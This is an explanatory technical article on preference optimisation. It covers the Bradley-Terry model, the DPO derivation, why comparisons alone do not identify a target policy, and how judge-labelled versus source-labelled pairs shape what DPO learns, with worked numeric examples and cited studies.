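# What preference data reveals about a target policy in preference optimisation

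## What are preference data, a reference policy and a target policy?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between responses. A person or a program looks at two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training then makes that response more likely relative to the other. Developers usually do this after training the model on large bodies of text and then on example answers to imitate. Each comparison carries little information because it records only which of two responses was judged better, whereas the trained model assigns a probability to every possible response. How far the comparisons determine those probabilities depends on what we assume a comparison records and on the model that training started from.

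### The data and the policies

A language model writes its response y to a prompt x one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole response, π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of the successive tokens and of stopping at the end. Researchers call the model a *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and treat the entire response as one action.

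Each example in preference data consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the data used to train OpenAI's InstructGPT models. The team hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, and the training set covered some 33,000 prompts. Most of the responses came from models that the team had already fine-tuned on example answers. The contractors agreed 72.6% of the time, so a second person would have reversed many of the labels.

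The judge need not be human. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used a sentiment classifier to compare continuations of film reviews. They had four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, which gave six pairs per opening. For dialogue, they used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, with 170,000 conversations that each end in two responses and a human label. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) points out that the triplet records which response was preferred, but not by how much, even though some projects do ask annotators how strong their preference is.

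The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the fixed model from which preference training starts and against which the trainer measures change. It is normally a model that has just been trained to imitate example answers. In the textbook procedure, the same model also writes both responses in every pair, but trainers can choose a reference policy that had no part in producing the data. For summarisation, Rafailov and colleagues used comparisons that other researchers had gathered on a different, similarly trained model. For the Anthropic dialogues, they had no suitable model, so they made one by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the chosen responses.

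The *target policy*, π*, is the policy the trainer wants to reach. It is usually defined as the solution to an optimisation problem that requires a score for each response.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Since labellers disagree, a model of their choices has to deal in probabilities. The usual one goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons. It gives each response a score r(x,y) and assumes that

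P(y beats y′ | x) = σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose one response scores 2 and another scores 1. The difference is 1, so the first response wins σ(1), or about 73%, of comparisons. It would win about 95% if the difference were 3, and half if the scores were equal. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds that the first response wins.

Labellers agree with one another less often than these probabilities might suggest. If two labellers each independently prefer the better response with probability 0.73, they agree only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²). The InstructGPT labellers agreed 72.6% of the time. That would require a probability of about 0.84 if every pair were equally hard, but pairs surely differ in difficulty.

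To estimate the scores from data, one searches for the function r that makes the recorded labels most probable. With y_w for the chosen and y_l for the rejected response, this means minimising the average of

−log σ(r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l)).

The model uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change its predictions. It also assumes that a single score per response can account for all the comparisons, which would be false if, for example, the preferences were cyclic.

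### The objective and its optimum

With scores in hand, a trainer could try to put all probability on the highest-scoring response. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons against it: the learned score is reliable only near the kind of responses on which it was fitted, and the policy would collapse onto a single answer. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference. For each prompt, the trainer looks for the policy π that maximises

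E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the responses that π produces. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over those responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The trainer sets β, and a smaller β allows π to move further from π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues used a β of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

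This problem has an exact solution, which they credit to earlier work and derive in full. Both terms are averages over π, so they combine into one:

E_π[r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

E_π[log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − r(x,y)/β].

The score can then move inside the logarithm, which becomes the log of π(y|x) divided by π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). That denominator is positive but does not sum to one over responses. Its sum is the *partition function*,

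Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β),

and dividing by it produces a proper probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

In terms of π*, the quantity to minimise is KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x). Z(x) does not depend on π, so we only need to minimise the KL divergence, which is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise. The optimum is therefore π*, the reference policy with each probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

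An invented case with three possible responses makes the formula easier to see.

| Response | Score | Reference policy | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| C | 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.95 |

At β = 1, the optimum still gives B more probability than C, although C has the higher score and wins 73% of comparisons with B. This is because the reference policy made B three times as likely as C, and C's one-point lead in score multiplies its probability relative to B by only e, about 2.7. At β = 0.25, the same lead multiplies it by about 55, and C gets nearly all the probability. A response with zero probability under the reference policy would stay at zero whatever its score.

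### How the partition function cancels

The formula runs from scores to a policy. DPO, short for Direct Preference Optimisation, comes from running it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the score gives

r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term looks fatal, because Z(x) is a sum over every response the model could write and is far too expensive to estimate for routine use. But the Bradley-Terry model asks only for the difference between two scores, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Each score contains the same β log Z(x), and subtraction removes it:

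r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) = β log(π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

In the three-response case at β = 1, the terms β log(π*/π_ref) are −0.77 for A, 0.23 for B and 1.23 for C. Each is the response's original score minus log Z, which is 0.77. The gap between C and B is still 1, so the probability that C is preferred to B is still σ(1), or 73%.

What remains is to put the policy in training, π_θ, in the place of the unknown π* and to fit it as one would fit scores. The DPO loss is the average over the dataset of

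−log σ(β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))).

The score of a response is thus β log(π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), called its *log-ratio reward*. Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, any Bradley-Terry score equals the log-ratio reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt.

Each training step pushes up the log-probability of the chosen response and pushes down that of the rejected one, more strongly when the current log-ratio rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so all the log-ratio rewards are zero and every pair has the same weight. The weighting appears to matter in practice, since the model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues left it out.

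### Two procedures for one objective

Before DPO, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first fitted a separate reward model of 6 billion parameters to the comparisons. They then generated responses with the policy to about 31,000 unlabelled prompts, scored each response with the reward model, and updated the policy using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm. A KL penalty at every token kept the policy close to its starting point. This procedure needs a second large model and fresh text from the policy throughout training.

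DPO needs neither. It computes the probabilities of the recorded responses under the policy in training and the frozen reference, and minimises an ordinary classification loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss, through the reference policy. This simplicity helped DPO spread. In *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course, Lambert recalls that many groups were struggling to build open-source RLHF pipelines when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, and that many DPO-trained models followed once people had found workable data and settings that autumn.

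RLHF and DPO aim at the same optimum but use the data differently. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues) describes RLHF as relying on two approximations. The first is that scores for single responses can replace pairwise preferences. The second is that a reward model fitted to the collected responses remains accurate on new responses from the policy. DPO avoids the second approximation by having no separate reward model, but as a result it receives no score for any response outside its pairs. The theoretical equivalence of the two procedures also assumes that the policy can represent any distribution, which *Beyond RLHF* (2025) calls unrealistic.

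Early results do not settle whether DPO or PPO works better. In summarisation experiments with models of at most 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's, with GPT-4 as the judge. *Beyond RLHF* treats PPO outperforming DPO as the common finding.

### Two meanings of "target policy"

"Target policy" can mean the optimum derived above, which depends on the reference policy. If training in the three-response case had started from a model that gave A, B and C equal probability, the optimum at β = 1 would have been 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67 instead of 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34, even with the same labels. The optimum also changes with β, so this target depends on both the annotators' preferences and the trainer's choices of reference policy and β.

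The other meaning of "target policy" is an ideal model that exists before anyone has chosen a reference policy or a value of β. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) suppose that an annotator has an implicit distribution over responses, p*, and prefers y to y′ with probability p*(y)/(p*(y) + p*(y′)). This is the Bradley-Terry model with log p* as the score. In the example, p* is 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, whatever model the trainer begins with. *Beyond RLHF* also posits a target language model first, then makes an assumption about how preferences reveal it.

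The same paper argues against treating the RLHF optimum as the goal. It holds that proving a method converges to the optimum of its own objective is a tautology. It also argues that a penalty for leaving the starting model should fade as data accumulate, yet the optimum becomes deterministic as β goes to zero, which nobody wants in a language model. A defender of the objective can reply that the penalty preserves variety in the responses as well as making up for scarce data. That is a fair reply, but it doesn't settle which reference policy and which β are right.

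Using DPO does not settle which of the two meanings applies. Dumoulin and colleagues show that if annotators judge responses by their improvement over the starting model, as assumed in the DPO loss, DPO recovers the annotators' own distribution. If annotators instead choose in proportion to p*, DPO produces π_ref(y) p*(y)^(1/β), rescaled to sum to one. Both assumptions can produce exactly the same comparison probabilities. *Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) makes a corresponding distinction between preferences that encode the target policy and preferences that encode the update from the reference to the target. If a judge picks C over B 73% of the time, the target may give C 2.7 times the probability of B or, like the optimum at β = 1, slightly less probability than B, depending on which target one means.

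## Do the comparisons alone single out one policy?

The comparisons alone do not single out one policy, even under ideal conditions. Suppose that a human or machine judge labels as many pairs as we like, eventually comparing every two responses to a prompt, and that the Bradley-Terry model describes the judge's choices exactly. A quantity is *identified* if the distribution of the data, together with assumptions like these, leaves only one possible value for it. The differences between scores are identified, but the target policy is not, because it also depends on a reference policy and a value of β, and the labels carry no information about either.

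### What unlimited labels determine

With unlimited labels, we would know how often each response beats every other. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that if the Bradley-Terry model is correct, the scores that minimise the usual training loss reproduce the true probability for almost every pair that occurs in the data. The difference between two responses' scores is the log-odds that one beats the other, so if A beats C 80% of the time, A's score is higher than C's by log 4, or about 1.39.

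Because the model uses only differences between scores, the comparisons determine the scores for each prompt x only up to an added constant f(x). *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) likewise notes that the labels determine reward differences within a prompt but not absolute rewards. Scores for different prompts are therefore not comparable. An answer that scores 3 on one question may be worse than an answer that scores 1 on another.

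This constant does not change the policy. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding f(x) to every score multiplies every weight π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) by the same factor exp(f(x)/β), which cancels when the weights are rescaled to sum to one. DPO in effect chooses the constant for which Z(x) equals 1. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves the corresponding result for an objective that rewards variety in the output instead of closeness to a reference.

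### A perfect fit for every reference policy and every β

Let r be a score that gives the true preference probabilities. For any reference policy π_ref that assigns every response a positive probability, and any β greater than zero, the optimal policy is π_ref exp(r/β), divided by Z(x) so that it sums to one. Its log-ratio reward is r(x,y) − β log Z(x). The last term cancels between two responses to the same prompt, as in the derivation of DPO, so the policy predicts σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)) for each pair, which is the true probability. This holds for every such π_ref and β, so each choice has a policy that fits the labels perfectly.

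Rafailov and colleagues use this result to argue that fitting a policy loses no generality compared with fitting a separate reward model. The result also means that a good fit is no evidence for the trainer's choice of reference policy or β.

For a given reference and β, only one policy fits the comparisons. If another policy also fitted, its log-ratio rewards could differ from r only by a constant for each prompt. It would then be proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), so after normalisation it would be the same policy. DPO therefore determines a single policy once the trainer has chosen the reference and β, but the labels are also consistent with other choices of the two.

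For any policy π that gives every response a positive probability, we can choose a reference proportional to π exp(−r/β), and π then fits the comparisons perfectly. So unless we know something about the reference, the comparisons don't rule out any such policy.

### Two readings of the same labels

The distinction that Won and colleagues draw between preferences that encode the target and preferences that encode the update gives two readings of the labels. In terms of the preference distribution p*, which is proportional to exp(r), they are:

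- the *direct reading*: p* ∝ (π*)^β, so π* ∝ (p*)^(1/β);
- the *difference reading*: p* ∝ (π*/π_ref)^β, so π* ∝ π_ref (p*)^(1/β).

The direct reading has the same form as the difference reading with a uniform reference, which gives every response the same probability. The proof above therefore covers it if the number of possible responses is finite, as when their length is capped. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) prove the result separately in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*. They show that the score β log π(y|x), which has no reference, can represent any Bradley-Terry score up to a constant for each prompt. Fitting this score corresponds to maximising expected reward plus β times the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability.

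A small example shows how much the targets can differ. Let exp(r) be 4 for response A, 2 for B and 1 for C. Then A beats B two-thirds of the time, B beats C two-thirds of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. The reference policy gives C the most probability and A the least.

| Policy | β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | – | 0.100 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| Target, direct reading | 1 | 0.571 | 0.286 | 0.143 |
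| Target, difference reading | 0.5 | 0.471 | 0.353 | 0.176 |
| Target, difference reading | 1 | 0.250 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Target, difference reading | 2 | 0.163 | 0.347 | 0.490 |

To get the last row, we raise 4, 2 and 1 to the power 1/2, which gives 2, 1.414 and 1. Multiplying by the reference probabilities gives 0.2, 0.424 and 0.6, and dividing by their sum, 1.224, gives the target.

We can check that this policy fits the labels. Its log-ratio rewards are 2 log(0.163/0.1) for A and 2 log(0.490/0.6) for C, which are 1.39 apart, so it predicts that A beats C 80% of the time. For the direct target, log(0.571/0.143) is also 1.39. Every target in the table makes the same prediction for every pair, so no number of further comparisons would help us choose among them. But a model that matched the direct target would produce A four times as often as C, while one that matched the last row would produce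 C three times as often as A.

### When the link is not logistic

Turning 80% into a score difference of 1.39 relied on the logistic function. If the noise in the judge's choices followed a standard normal distribution instead, 80% would correspond to a difference of 0.84. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, asks what remains identified if we assume only that

P(y beats y′ | x) = Φ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)),

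where the *link* Φ is an unknown increasing function, the same for every pair.

Let h(x,y) be log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π* is the optimum for this score. The score equals βh plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so the probability that y is preferred to y′ is Φ(β(h(x,y) − h(x,y′))). Since Φ is unknown, we can absorb β into it and write this probability as Ψ(h(x,y) − h(x,y′)), where Ψ(u) = Φ(βu) is also unknown. Econometricians call this a *single-index model* because the prompt and the two responses affect the label only through one number, h(x,y) − h(x,y′).

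Even if we don't know the link, we can learn more from the comparisons than the ranking of the responses, because gaps between scores add up. A's lead over C is its lead over B plus B's lead over C. In the example, A beats B as often as B beats C. If the link is strictly increasing, equal probabilities mean equal gaps, so B's score lies halfway between the other two. We then know the scores up to a positive scale factor and an added constant. If A had beaten B 70% of the time and B had beaten C 60% of the time, we would know only that the gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C.

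To measure unequal gaps against each other, we need many more triples of responses. Kallus's richness condition covers every possible gap u and every small enough gap v for which u + v stays within the range of gaps. For each such u and v, some prompt must have three responses where the first leads the second by u and the second leads the third by v, and all three pairings must be able to occur in the data. The triples can come from different prompts because all prompts share one link.

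Suppose now that two scores both explain the labels. Each gap under one score must be a non-decreasing function m of the gap under the other, and adding the gaps along a triple requires

m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v).

This is Cauchy's functional equation. Its only non-decreasing solutions have the form m(u) = au, where a ≥ 0. The score is therefore identified up to scale and a constant for each prompt.

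If each prompt had only two possible responses, there would be no triples, and the argument would show only that swapping the responses reverses the sign of the gap. For language models, the condition that the gaps fill an interval is an idealisation. Prompts and responses are discrete, so the gaps can come close to filling it but never fill it completely.

### A target that does not need the scale

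Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β. Without a known link, the comparisons don't determine the scale of the scores, so all three difference-reading targets in the table are possible even for a trainer who has fixed the reference policy and set β to 1.

Preference labels may not determine the scale of the scores even when the link is logistic. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) models several annotators, each with a reliability that multiplies the score difference inside the logistic function. The labels determine only the product, so a reliable annotator who sees small differences in quality produces labels with the same probabilities as an unreliable one who sees large differences. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) finds a similar ambiguity when each response's score has its own mean and standard deviation. Multiplying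 all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number leaves every preference probability unchanged. The paper resolves this ambiguity with outside information about where individual responses fall relative to two fixed thresholds.

Kallus instead defines the target so that the scale of the rewards doesn't matter. The target is the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose average KL divergence from the reference is at most a budget, κ. It is still proportional to π_ref exp(r/β), but β is now whatever value makes the average divergence equal κ. Doubling every reward also doubles β, so r/β and the policy stay the same.

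In the example, a budget of about 0.14 gives the target (0.25, 0.375, 0.375), and a budget of about 0.57 gives (0.471, 0.353, 0.176). A budget above log 10, or 2.30, would let the trainer put all the probability on A, and the constraint would have no effect.

Kallus proposes three ways to train a policy without assuming a link. The first alternates between fitting an increasing curve to the labels and improving the policy. The second uses regression during training to estimate the probability of winning at each score gap. The third compares pairs with each other and favours policies that give larger score gaps to pairs the first response won than to pairs it lost. After training, a search over β brings the divergence to the budget, using prompts but no further labels.

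Kallus tested these methods on simulated preferences with ten possible responses per prompt and 1,000 labelled pairs, repeating the experiment 1,000 times. These methods and DPO all did well when the true link was logistic. As the link moved away from the logistic curve, DPO's average reward fell, while the regression method did best throughout. In a small test with a language model of 0.6 billion parameters, DPO again did worse under the wrong link, but the two methods that estimate the link were noisy. Kallus generated the labels in that test from a reward model, using links he chose. The experiments therefore tested how well each method tolerates a wrong link, but not whether human judgements follow a logistic one.

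The assumption that all pairs share one link also matters. Judges might be nearly unanimous about short factual answers and erratic about long essays, even when the difference in quality is the same. If we assume only that the better response wins more than half the time, any score that ranks the responses to each prompt in the same order fits the data. B could then lie anywhere between A and C, and a KL budget would no longer be enough to identify the target.

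### Information from outside the comparisons

We could decide between the direct and difference readings if we had an explicit model of how annotators choose. If they favour responses in proportion to the target's probabilities, the direct row of the table is correct. If they judge improvement over an existing model, we also need to know which model, and the value of β that relates the improvement to their choices.

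Collecting more labels cannot provide this knowledge. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators whose choices depend on their default leanings and on how much attention they give to the rewards. For any candidate rewards and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the comparison probabilities exactly. The paper argues that a larger reward model or a Bayesian prior (assumptions about which rewards are likely before seeing the data) would not remove this ambiguity.

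A KL budget determines how far to move from a given reference, but the trainer still has to choose the reference and the size of the budget. In their sentiment experiment, for example, Rafailov and colleagues had the classifier that generated the labels, so they could measure the true reward and plot it against the divergence from the reference. DPO achieved the highest reward at every divergence they examined, but a trainer cannot tell from such a curve how large a divergence to accept.

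The third possibility is to train several policies and compare them on an external measure of quality. Liu and colleagues did this with two 7-billion-parameter models, one based on Mistral and one based on Llama 2 (Tulu 2). They trained both on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 64,000 pairs built from GPT-4's ratings. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, a length-corrected benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers with its own.

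With its starting model as the reference, the Mistral model scored 14.0 on the benchmark at β = 0.1, 16.3 at β = 0.01 and 12.4 at β = 0.005. Over the same range, its log-ratio reward ranked between 72% and 77% of held-out pairs correctly. That accuracy was highest at β = 0.005, so choosing β by accuracy on further comparisons would have selected the Mistral model with the lowest benchmark score. At the same β, Tulu's log-ratio reward ranked 75% of the pairs correctly, although the model's output had degenerated.

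The choice of reference made a difference too:

| Reference policy in training | Mistral model, best score | Tulu 2 model, best score |
|---|---|---|
| Its own starting model | 16.25 | 10.46 |
| A stronger 7-billion-parameter Mistral model | 20.25 | 7.85 |
| Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters | 15.37 | 11.17 |

Each model did best with a stronger reference from its own family. Trained without a reference, the Mistral model scored 12.8 at best, with answers about twice as long as those from DPO.

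These scores come from finite training runs, so they depend on how well each optimisation went as well as on its target. A trainer who uses such a benchmark to choose β and the reference also adopts the evaluator's standard of quality. Here GPT-4 had already rated the training responses, so the labels and the benchmark probably reflect many of the same preferences. If human annotators had supplied the labels and GPT-4 were still the evaluator, the highest-scoring policy could be further from the one the annotators wanted.

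## How does the way the pairs were made change what they reveal?

The previous section assumed that a judge had compared the two responses in every pair, but many datasets have no judge. A developer can take one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and mark the stronger model's response as chosen without anyone reading either. Both kinds of dataset use the same triplet format, and DPO trains on both in the same way. However, the score that explains the labels is the judge's opinion of a response in *judge-labelled pairs*, while in *source-labelled pairs* it measures how much more often one generator writes that response than the other does.

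### The conditional preference distribution

Pukdee and colleagues begin with the triplets instead of assuming that scores exist. Let P(x,y,y′) be the probability that a triplet taken at random from the data has prompt x, chosen response y and rejected response y′. For two different responses that occur together, the *conditional preference distribution* gives the probability that y is the chosen one. By Bayes' rule, this is

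ω(y beats y′ | x) = P(x,y,y′) / (P(x,y,y′) + P(x,y′,y)).

If A and C appear together 1,000 times under a prompt, and A is the chosen response in 800 of those triplets, ω is 80%, regardless of whether a reader preferred A or a script put A in the "chosen" column.

The odds that y beats y′ are P(x,y,y′)/P(x,y′,y). A Bradley-Terry score exists exactly when these odds split into one factor for each response, so that some strictly positive function h satisfies

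P(x,y,y′) / P(x,y′,y) = h(x,y) / h(x,y′)

for every pair that occurs. To see why, note that under the Bradley-Terry model the odds are exp(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)), so h = exp(r) meets the condition. In the other direction, if we have such an h, then r = log h is a score that gives the right odds.

### When a judge supplies the label

Suppose that one model, μ, writes both responses independently, and a judge with score r then picks the better one as the Bradley-Terry model describes. For two different responses,

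P(x,y,y′) = 2 P(x) μ(y|x) μ(y′|x) σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)).

The factor of 2 appears because μ could have generated the two responses in either order. Swapping y and y′ changes only the last factor, so all the factors involving the sampler cancel from the odds, leaving exp(r(x,y) − r(x,y′)).

For the earlier judge, exp(r) is 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. If μ writes the three responses with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, then 12% of its pairs consist of A and C. A beats C in 9.6% of all pairs, and C beats A in 2.4%. If μ writes all three equally often, 22.2% of pairs consist of A and C, with A beating C in 17.8% of all pairs and C beating A in 4.4%. In both cases, A wins 80% of the pairs that consist of A and C.

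The two responses can come from different models. Any method of selecting pairs cancels in this way, as long as the label depends only on the prompt and the two texts. The cancellation fails if the judge knows which model wrote each response and favours one model. It also fails if the developer filters the pairs after labelling, for example by keeping only pairs where the longer response won.

### When the source supplies the label

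Now suppose that the chosen response always comes from a generator p+ and the rejected one, independently, from a generator p−. Then

P(x,y,y′) = P(x) p+(y|x) p−(y′|x).

Pukdee and colleagues call this *positive–negative conditional independence*: for a given prompt, knowing the rejected response tells us nothing about the chosen one. The odds that y beats y′ are

p+(y|x) p−(y′|x) / (p+(y′|x) p−(y|x)).

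These split into one factor for each response, with h = p+/p−, so the score is

r(x,y) = log(p+(y|x) / p−(y|x)).

| Response | p+ | p− | p+/p− | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.00 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.92 |

In this invented case, A is chosen over C in 25% of triplets (0.5 × 0.5) and C over A in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so A is the chosen answer in 86% of the pairs that contain both. The calculation involves no judgement of quality, so the labels would favour A just as strongly if C were the better answer. B scores zero, however good it is, because both generators write it equally often.

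In their representability theorem, Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the chosen and rejected responses are independent given the prompt, a Bradley-Terry model with score log(p+/p−) describes the conditional preference distribution. They also prove the converse, that any conditional preference distribution described by a Bradley-Terry model with score r can be produced by a pair of independent generators. The rejected responses can come from any distribution μ that gives every response a positive probability, and the chosen ones then come from μ exp(r), rescaled to sum to one.

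The converse does not imply that the data came from two such generators. In judge-labelled pairs, the chosen and rejected responses are generally not independent, because whether a response wins depends on its opponent. But a judge that scores A, B and C at 0.92, 0 and −0.92 would also prefer A to C 86% of the time. We need to know how the developer made the pairs to tell whether a score of 0.92 reflects a judge's opinion or a difference between two generators.

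### What DPO learns from two generators

As before, the policy that fits the labels is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). With log(p+/p−) as the score, this becomes

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) (p+(y|x)/p−(y|x))^(1/β).

The generators supply the ratio, and the trainer supplies the reference policy and β. With the same generators as before and β = 1, three reference policies lead to three different results:

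| Reference policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.316 | 0.380 | 0.304 |
| Equal to p−: (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Equal to p+: (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.767 | 0.184 | 0.049 |

For the first row, we multiply 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 by 2.5, 1 and 0.4 to get 0.25, 0.3 and 0.24, and divide by their sum, 0.79. If the reference is p−, it cancels the denominator and DPO reproduces p+. If the reference is p+, the trained policy moves past p+ and gives A a probability of 0.767 where p+ gave it 0.5. A trainer who wanted p+ itself would have overshot. (Won and colleagues use the same relationship in reverse to find which rejected responses would lead to a given target.)

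The formula also predicts the results of two control experiments. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses inverts the ratio and moves the policy in the opposite direction. Drawing both responses from the same generator makes every ratio 1, so the policy should not change.

At the common setting of β = 0.1, the ratio is raised to the tenth power, and the first reference policy in the table would end up giving A a probability of 99.97%. The ratio between two generators can be much more extreme than 2.5 for responses hundreds of tokens long, so training runs probably stop well short of this optimum.

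### When one response is an edit of the other

Developers sometimes make a pair by revising a response, perhaps to correct a mistake, and marking the revision as chosen. The revision shares much of its text with the original, so much of the chosen response can be predicted from the rejected one, and the independence condition fails. Pukdee and colleagues mention that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit such pairs.

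Imagine an editor who receives equal numbers of terse answers (A), detailed answers (B) and heavily formatted answers (C). The editor usually expands terse answers, adds formatting to detailed ones and cuts formatted ones down to terse ones:

| Original (rejected) | Revised to A | Revised to B | Revised to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 80% | 20% |
| B | 20% | – | 80% |
| C | 80% | 20% | – |

In the resulting data, B beats A 80% of the time, C beats B 80% of the time, and A beats C 80% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, so a Bradley-Terry fit can only approximate it. Each answer also makes up a third of the chosen responses and a third of the rejected ones. If we applied the formula for independent generators to these overall frequencies, every score would be zero and we would expect every pair to split evenly.

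Editing doesn't always produce cycles. If the odds still satisfy the factorisation condition, a score exists, but it need not equal log(p+/p−). But if the editor turns one text into another and never the reverse, the revision wins every time, and no finite score difference gives a probability of 100%.

### Two weak models and a stronger student

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested source-labelled pairs on a large scale. They hypothesised that a model can improve by learning the difference in quality between two responses, even if neither is better than what it already writes. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open 8-billion-parameter model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences. For each of about 265,000 prompts, they took the chosen response from a small model and the rejected one from a smaller model in the same family, without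 any person or model judging the responses.

The baseline for comparison was Tülu 3's own preference data. Much larger models wrote many of the responses in that data, and GPT-4o scored them. Performance is the average score on 11 benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and other skills.

| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Tülu's average after training |
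|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | – | 63.0 |

The formula for two generators partly explains this. Imitating the chosen responses would pull the student towards p+, a weaker or roughly equal model. DPO instead multiplies the student's own probabilities by p+/p−. If both small models make a mistake equally often, its ratio is 1, so it gains no weight relative to other responses with a ratio of 1. If the larger of the two is right more often, the ratio tends to favour correct answers, so even a stronger student can benefit.

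In another experiment, Geng and colleagues trained the student, Llama 3.1 8B, on pairs whose chosen responses it had written itself, which corresponds to the case where the reference policy equals p+. The rejected responses came from Llama 3.2 3B, and the pairs covered 50,000 prompts. The student's average over eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the pairs, it fell to 63.2 instead, and when the model imitated its own responses, it fell to 62.7. The directions agree with the formula for DPO, although a gain of 0.4 points is small.

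The formula stops being useful for these responses because Geng and colleagues used greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, so each model produced exactly one response per prompt. Where the two responses differ, the chosen one has probability 1 under the model that produced it and 0 under the other model. The ratio is then infinite for the chosen response, zero for the rejected one and undefined for everything else. The benefit must therefore come from how the network generalises from one prompt to another and from when training stops.

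A simpler test clearly shows this dependence on generalisation. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on responses with different numbers of bold section headings. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 of these headings per response.

| Training | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitating responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
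| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

Reversing the pairs reversed the effect, and pairs with equal numbers of headings changed almost nothing, as the formula predicts. But no generator in this experiment wrote responses with 81 headings, so p+/p− is undefined for such responses. The network appears to have learned that more headings are better and applied this far outside the data, until almost every word was a heading. Extrapolation like this could improve a policy on a mathematics benchmark, but here it ruined the writing.

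Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression. Each model is a vector of weights, θ, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its vector and the true one. Training the student to prefer the stronger teacher's labels to the weaker teacher's moves its weights, on average, in the direction

θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖,

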